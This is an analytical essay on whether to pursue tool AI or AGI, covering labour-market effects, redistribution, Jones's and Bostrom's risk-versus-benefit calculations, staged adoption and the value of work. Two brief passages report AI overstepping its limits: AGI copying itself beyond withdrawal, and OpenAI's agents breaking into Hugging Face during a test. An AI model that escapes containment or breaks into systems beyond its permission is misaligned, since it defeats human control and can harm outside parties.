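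Agrawal and colleagues advise policymakers to look at outcomes instead of asking whether a system copies a human skill. One way to do this is for developers to assess a system's effect on the demand for labour throughout its development, as *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) proposes. Korinek (2023) lists five kinds of effect to consider, including the direct effect on jobs, the effect of higher demand, and the movement of workers to other industries. These forecasts will often be wrong, but developers have relevant information about how customers will use their products, especially if they advertise them as a way to cut staff.

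Governments could also wait to pay subsidies until they see how wages and jobs change. This would avoid some prediction errors, but officials would struggle to tell how much of the change the technology caused. Firms could game the rules as well, for instance by keeping one employee in a token role so that an automated system counts as assisting a worker.

The best reply to the objection is that officials can tax labour less and capital more without judging how any machine affects workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that this reform would raise employment by more than three times as much as the automation tax, which does require officials to identify the tasks in which people have the advantage. The objection is therefore much stronger against taxes and subsidies for particular technologies than against removing the existing tax bias towards capital.

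### What a ban on AGI would change

Whether a ban on AGI applied to a system would depend on how autonomous, general and capable the system was, so officials would not need to predict its effect on jobs. The ban would remove the most complete substitute for labour, but developers could still automate existing tasks one by one. A hospital might buy one program that codes bills, another that pursues insurers for payment and a third that answers patients' calls. None would come close to AGI, but together they could replace most of the billing department.

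Aguirre expects companies under a ban to invest in making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised. Customer demand would determine whether those systems assist people or replace them, and a ban would not change that demand. The tax advantage for machines and the incentive to replace workers who earn a premium would both remain.

A ban on AGI could make some assistive tools a better investment. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that firms which expect AGI within a few years may see little point in developing pro-worker technology. A training system that costs $10 million to develop and earns $2 million a year must stay in use for more than five years to make a profit. An investor who expects AGI to make it obsolete in three will not fund it. A credible ban would remove that fear and so encourage investment in both pro-worker tools and narrow automation. Pro-worker tools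 might benefit more, because they can take years to develop, while many automation products are ready to sell.

Governments can start steering AI towards assisting workers without banning AGI, for example by cutting taxes on labour or paying for better teaching tools. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend such measures partly because they think AGI is distant and nobody should plan as if it were certain. If AGI became cheap, the economy would probably pass the point at which Korinek and Stiglitz would switch from steering to redistribution. A ban would therefore be most useful for keeping steering effective over the long term.

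Aguirre doesn't expect a ban to be enough to protect incomes. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that avoiding widespread hardship will probably require a universal basic income or universal basic assets, which would give everyone a stake in the economy's wealth. He also wants society to reward human-centred work that is hard to automate, and suggests royalties for people whose data train AI.

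### Sharing the proceeds of AGI

If a world with only tool AI would need a basic income anyway, a government could allow AGI and pay a larger one. It could raise the money by taxing capital or AI companies, or by owning a share of the companies. Aguirre mentions a sovereign wealth fund that would use part of the tax paid by AI companies to buy their shares, and would pay dividends to the public. He proposes it for a world without AGI, but it could also distribute the profits from AGI.

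Suppose the earlier economy of 100 workers, in which output requires calculation and repair, has 9,600 units of compute. In one version, machines can only calculate. In the other, they can also do repairs, and the government taxes income from compute at 16 per cent and divides the revenue among the workers.

| Per day | Machines only calculate | Machines do everything, with a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $98,000 | $250,000 |
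| Wage | $490 | $100 |
| Payment from the government | None | $390 |
| Worker's total income | $490 | $490 |
| Left for the owners of compute | $49,000 | $201,000 |
| Output lost if all workers strike | All of it | 4% |

The workers are equally well off, and the owners are about four times richer. Even if the government wasted 50 cents for every dollar it delivered, a tax of 24 per cent would be enough. The gap in output is unusually large in this example. If the AGI economy were only 65 per cent larger, as Sytsma's median growth rates imply, and workers' shares of income were the same as in the table, the tax would have to be about 27 per cent, assuming no waste. AGI with redistribution would produce more output than tool AI and could in principle leave workers with more.

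The two economies differ more in how secure the income is. In the first, employers pay $490 because they can't produce anything without repairs. In the second, $390 depends on a political decision, and workers could no longer defend it by threatening a damaging strike. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that a country could sustain the large transfers needed if AI displaced much of the workforce. Even a 2 per cent chance each year that a government ends the payments for good adds up to about a one in three chance over 20 years.

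Political support can protect people's income even when they lack economic power. Pensioners can't strike, yet democracies have paid them for generations because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. A basic income for every voter might be just as popular. It would be less safe in a country where elections mattered little, or where the owners of AGI had enough influence to override them. Shares in a public fund might last longer than yearly payments, since people tend to defend what they own, though a government could still raid the fund.

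Redistribution also stops at national borders. The United States could tax the companies that own AGI, but a country whose workers lost their jobs to American AGI would have much less to tax. Its government could tax purchases of AI services or hope for a share of the profits from abroad.

A tools-only policy also has a political weakness, because it protects workers only as long as the ban on AGI holds. If another country built AGI and sold its labour abroad, the repairers' wage could fall to $100 with no system of payments in place. Workers could use their bargaining power to defend the ban at home, but they would have little influence over a foreign government that broke it.

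Each of the two approaches can therefore protect against the failure of the other. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of *Steering Technological Progress* recommends steering technology in the short term while building new systems for the long term. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) likewise argues that different policies suit different phases of AI's effect on work. A practical reason to begin redistribution early is that workers are in the best position to demand a public fund, or a guaranteed share of AI's profits, while the economy still needs them.

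## The cost of waiting and the risk that would justify it

Even if AGI would add a great deal that tools can't, giving it up could still be the right choice if building it might end in catastrophe. Sytsma's break-even values put a price on avoiding that risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify giving up AGI.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

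In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones imagines a planner deciding whether to use advanced AI. Consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year without it and 10 per cent with it, but there is a one-time chance that everybody dies as soon as people start using it. The planner should accept if that chance is below a certain cutoff.

The cutoff depends on how much extra consumption improves a life. Jones uses a standard utility function:

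u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with the present American average set to 1, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. Death has a utility of zero, so the constant ū has to be large enough to make life worth living. Jones sets it using an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American, or six times average yearly consumption.

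With γ at 2, that makes ū equal to 7, and the function becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. If the alternative were to stay at today's level for ever, the planner would accept a risk δ for infinite wealth up to the point where

(1 − δ) × 7 = 6

which gives 14 per cent. The economy would grow without AI too, so the true cutoff is only 7 per cent. With γ at 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.7, without limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth.

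For finite growth, Jones adds up utility over time. With γ at 2, the total per person is

W = 7 / r − 1 / (r + g)

where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which the future counts for less. In his main example r is 2 per cent, half of it for impatience and half because 1 per cent of people die each year. Without AI, W is 350 − 25 = 325. With growth of 10 per cent it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gain is about 5 per cent of the total, so the planner should refuse any risk above 4.9 per cent.

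Medical progress changes this result far more than growth does. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, r falls to 1.5 per cent and W rises to 458. The cutoff is then 29 per cent:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
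| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones writes that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". People who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, but each extra year of life is worth as much to them as the one before. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26 per cent risk of extinction even if AI added nothing to growth. For people in rich countries, the case for accepting the risk of AGI therefore rests almost entirely on its medical benefits. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to accept the risk.

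Jones compares advanced AI with no AI, whereas Aguirre proposes to keep the tools. The same formula can make that comparison. In the table below, AGI always brings growth of 10 per cent and a death rate of 0.5 per cent, and γ is 2:

| World without AGI | Growth | Death rate | Highest acceptable risk from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 29% |
| Tools raise growth only | 3% | 1% | 28% |
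| Tools also prevent a quarter of deaths | 3% | 0.75% | 17% |
| Tools also prevent half of deaths | 3% | 0.5% | 3% |

The planner would reject AGI over even a small chance of catastrophe if biologists with good tools could match its cures, but would otherwise accept a risk that most people would find appalling. The first premise, that tools would yield most of the gains, therefore matters much more for medicine than for economic growth.

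These cutoffs should not be taken as safety standards, because they depend on parameters that, as Jones stresses, nobody can measure precisely. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Caring more about the future can lower or raise the cutoff. If the planner hardly discounts the future, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7 to 3 per cent when lives stay the same length, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent when they double, because the many people born later would also live longer.

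### Finding out whether a technology is dangerous

Jones's planner decides once for the whole economy, but a real society can start small and learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that adopts a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster, but a disaster may reveal that it is harmful. If that happens, some sectors already using it can't switch back, and the more capable the technology is, the more damage they suffer.

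The example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that, if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. If a disaster came, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce.

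The best plan is to introduce the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later. Under this plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. In both cases, the formula implies that no more than about 5 per cent of sectors should be using it after 20 years.

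It may seem odd that a better technology should spread more slowly. The reason is that the harm grows along with the technology. The planner discounts the future at 4 per cent, so permanent damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6 per cent has a present value of

1 / (0.04 − 0.026) ≈ $71

At 3.8 per cent, the same damage costs $500, but a short delay removes only a small part of the long-run benefit. The size of this effect depends heavily on how close growth is to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the effect reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

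Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. They argue that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use.

A small example based on his model shows how much this matters. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 per cent chance of also doing harm of 3 in each period. If half the economy uses it in the first period, any harm has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered before the second. If the whole economy uses it, any harm is certain to be discovered by then.

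| Use in the first period | Expected value if people can stop | Expected value if they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half the economy | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Whole economy | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If people can abandon the technology, they should adopt it everywhere at once to see what happens. Otherwise, they should try it in part of the economy first. Waiting is the worst choice in both cases because people learn nothing from it.

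Tool AI fits the advice for reversible technology fairly well, since a hospital can usually stop using a diagnostic program. AGI fits it badly, because a company might be unable to withdraw an AGI that had copied itself elsewhere, and if AGI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Testing in isolation seems a sensible compromise, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends letting regulators require experiments in a restricted setting before they decide whether to release or withdraw a system. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the experiments themselves can do harm outside the laboratory.

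### Those who would die in the meantime

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's fallback argument is that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas rushing could destroy everything. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". Suppose building AGI now has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and ten years of safety research would cut that to 5 per cent. Waiting would then raise humanity's chance of a good outcome from 80 to 95 per cent.

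"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Over 20 years that is more than 1.2 billion, or roughly 15 per cent of the people now alive. AGI would not have saved all of them, and tools might save some, but anyone whom only AGI could have cured in time would lose that benefit entirely.

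Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, call the wish to delay full automation "misguided", partly because new cures could greatly extend the lives of billions of people. They say little about the chance that AGI kills those same people. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, weighs that risk against the benefit of earlier cures.

He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering risky surgery. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance x of killing everyone satisfied

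(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any chance below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best time to launch depends on how high the risk is at the start and how fast research reduces it. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a case in which research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best plan is to launch immediately. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months, and at 50 per cent it is about nine years.

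These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that everybody has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. On that assumption about 200 million people would die next year, three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short wait than at a constant rate.

The earlier ten-year wait shows the difference. The table gives each person's chance of living to see AGI and surviving its launch:

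| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Launch now (20% risk) | Wait ten years (5% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 80% | 74% |
| Average person, actual rate | 0.75% | 80% | 88% |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.1% | 80% | 94% |
| Person of about 80 | 8% | 80% | 41% |

At the actual death rate, the average person does better by waiting, but the old and the sick do not. Bostrom points out that they, and people whose lives are now poor or miserable, have the most to gain from an early launch. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour moving sooner. People in those groups may still disagree. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, fears an AI apocalypse will kill him before he turns 65 and finds Bostrom's argument abhorrent.

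The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom does this deliberately and says a full assessment would have to include them. In 2003 he argued that once future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. The table shows why the two views differ. An 80-year-old may reasonably prefer to launch now, even though waiting cuts the chance of losing every future generation from 20 to 5 per cent.

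### A pause is not a ban

Option value comes from being able to build AGI later, so it can't justify never building it. Supporters of waiting should be able to say what evidence would end the wait, such as a proof that people can always shut the system down. In Bostrom's calculations, never launching is the best choice only if the danger is very high and research can't reduce it.

Bostrom warns that a short pause might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, or that governments might build an oppressive system of control to enforce it. He also worries that if a pause stops the training of AI models but lets chips and algorithms improve, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends.

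He would prefer to reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first months, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. Aguirre would stop before anyone builds the system, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports his position. A company that already had AGI would also be under great pressure to sell it.

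Medical tools could make a longer wait acceptable. Bostrom gives the example of a therapy, developed without AGI, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. Most people could then expect to live another 50 years, and it might make sense to spend those years making AGI safe. Bottlenecks in medicine also make waiting more acceptable, because delaying AGI would do little harm if clinical trials would hold up cures whether AGI or a chemist found them.

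Anybody who opposes even a safe AGI needs reasons other than the risk of accidents. Economic output leaves out at least two things that people might want to protect: the value of work itself and the political influence that comes from being needed.

### What work provides besides pay

GDP measures what a worker produces but not what she values about her job besides the pay. If she would give up $10,000 a year to keep working, then losing the job leaves her the equivalent of $10,000 a year worse off, even if her wage is fully replaced.

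Losing a job can do great harm. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs when their employers cut staff in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the following year, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher after 20 years. But the men who lost the most income also tended to have the largest increases in mortality, so the study can't separate the harm of losing the work from the harm of losing the pay.

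In an experiment in Bangladesh, described in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) offered some Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others a similar amount of money without requiring work. The work improved the refugees' mental wellbeing, but the money alone did not. Two-thirds of those who had worked were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is the best evidence that work has value beyond the income it provides, although people confined to a refugee camp have unusually few other ways to spend their time.

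Lottery winners, by contrast, gain money and can keep their jobs. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won $500,000 would earn roughly $5,000 a year less. Winners may have kept working because they like it, or because few prizes are large enough to live on. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. Most of them still had work, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about life in a society without jobs.

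The best reply to this concern is that people need purpose, company and respect, and a paid job is only one way to get them. Many retired people live well without one. Unemployment is humiliating partly because other people are working, and that shame might fade if nobody had to work. Money could also make up for some of the loss. In the earlier example of 100 workers, a tax on compute left everyone with the same $490 a day under AGI as under tools. Paying each worker another $50 a day would raise that tax by only about two percentage points.

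A payment can't make somebody needed, though. A retired nurse can look back on patients who depended on her, while a young person in an economy run by AGI might never have anyone depend on their work. People could still be needed by their families and friends, but it is hard to know in advance whether that would be enough. Tool AI is the more cautious choice, but it would protect only the jobs that tools don't replace. The evidence is also not a reason to preserve dull or dangerous work that people do only for the money.

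### Political influence from being needed

Workers' bargaining power affects both their wages and how they are governed. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials has a practical reason to keep their cooperation. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, that reason would weaken. *Keep the Future Human* warns that AGI would concentrate power in whichever companies or governments controlled it, because it could replace whole groups of people.

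Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since their governments can live on revenue that requires few workers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that greater reliance on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even if the state no longer needs most people's labour.

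AGI would be a harder test for democracy than oil wealth. A ruler who lives on oil money still needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders, but AGI could do both jobs. A population that could no longer strike, withhold taxes or count on soldiers to disobey would have little besides the law to protect its vote.

Slavery in the American South is also strong evidence against the idea that being needed protects people. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and used violence to control them because they were valuable, yet those workers had no vote and no wage. Being needed helps workers only if they are also free to refuse work, which depends on laws, unions and courts. Those institutions would deserve protection whether or not anyone builds AGI.

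Tool AI also protects against concentrated power less than its supporters might hope. A surveillance program can be narrow and fully under human control and still let ten police officers do the work of a thousand. Aguirre accepts that AI could concentrate power even if nobody built AGI, and he proposes public ownership and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users as partial remedies.

### If the chance of catastrophe were zero

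If AGI had no chance of causing a catastrophe, Jones's planner would adopt it in every case above, and Bostrom's would launch it immediately. Research to prevent a catastrophe would be pointless, and in each year of waiting, people would die whom AGI could have saved but tools could not. The case for a pause to make AGI safe therefore depends entirely on how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would make it less likely.

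The concerns about work and political influence would remain. Jones's formula gives a threshold for how serious they would have to be to favour tools, because a 3 per cent chance of losing everything reduces expected welfare by as much as making every life 3 per cent less worth living. If tools halved the death rate, as AGI would, the loss of work and influence would have to make life after AGI more than 3 per cent less valuable for people to be better off with tools. If tools prevented only a quarter of deaths, that loss would have to exceed 17 per cent.

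Part of the argument for waiting would also still hold. Even if nobody died, people could permanently lose their political power to the owners of AGI. A delay could then be worthwhile, but only if governments used it to secure voting rights and public ownership.
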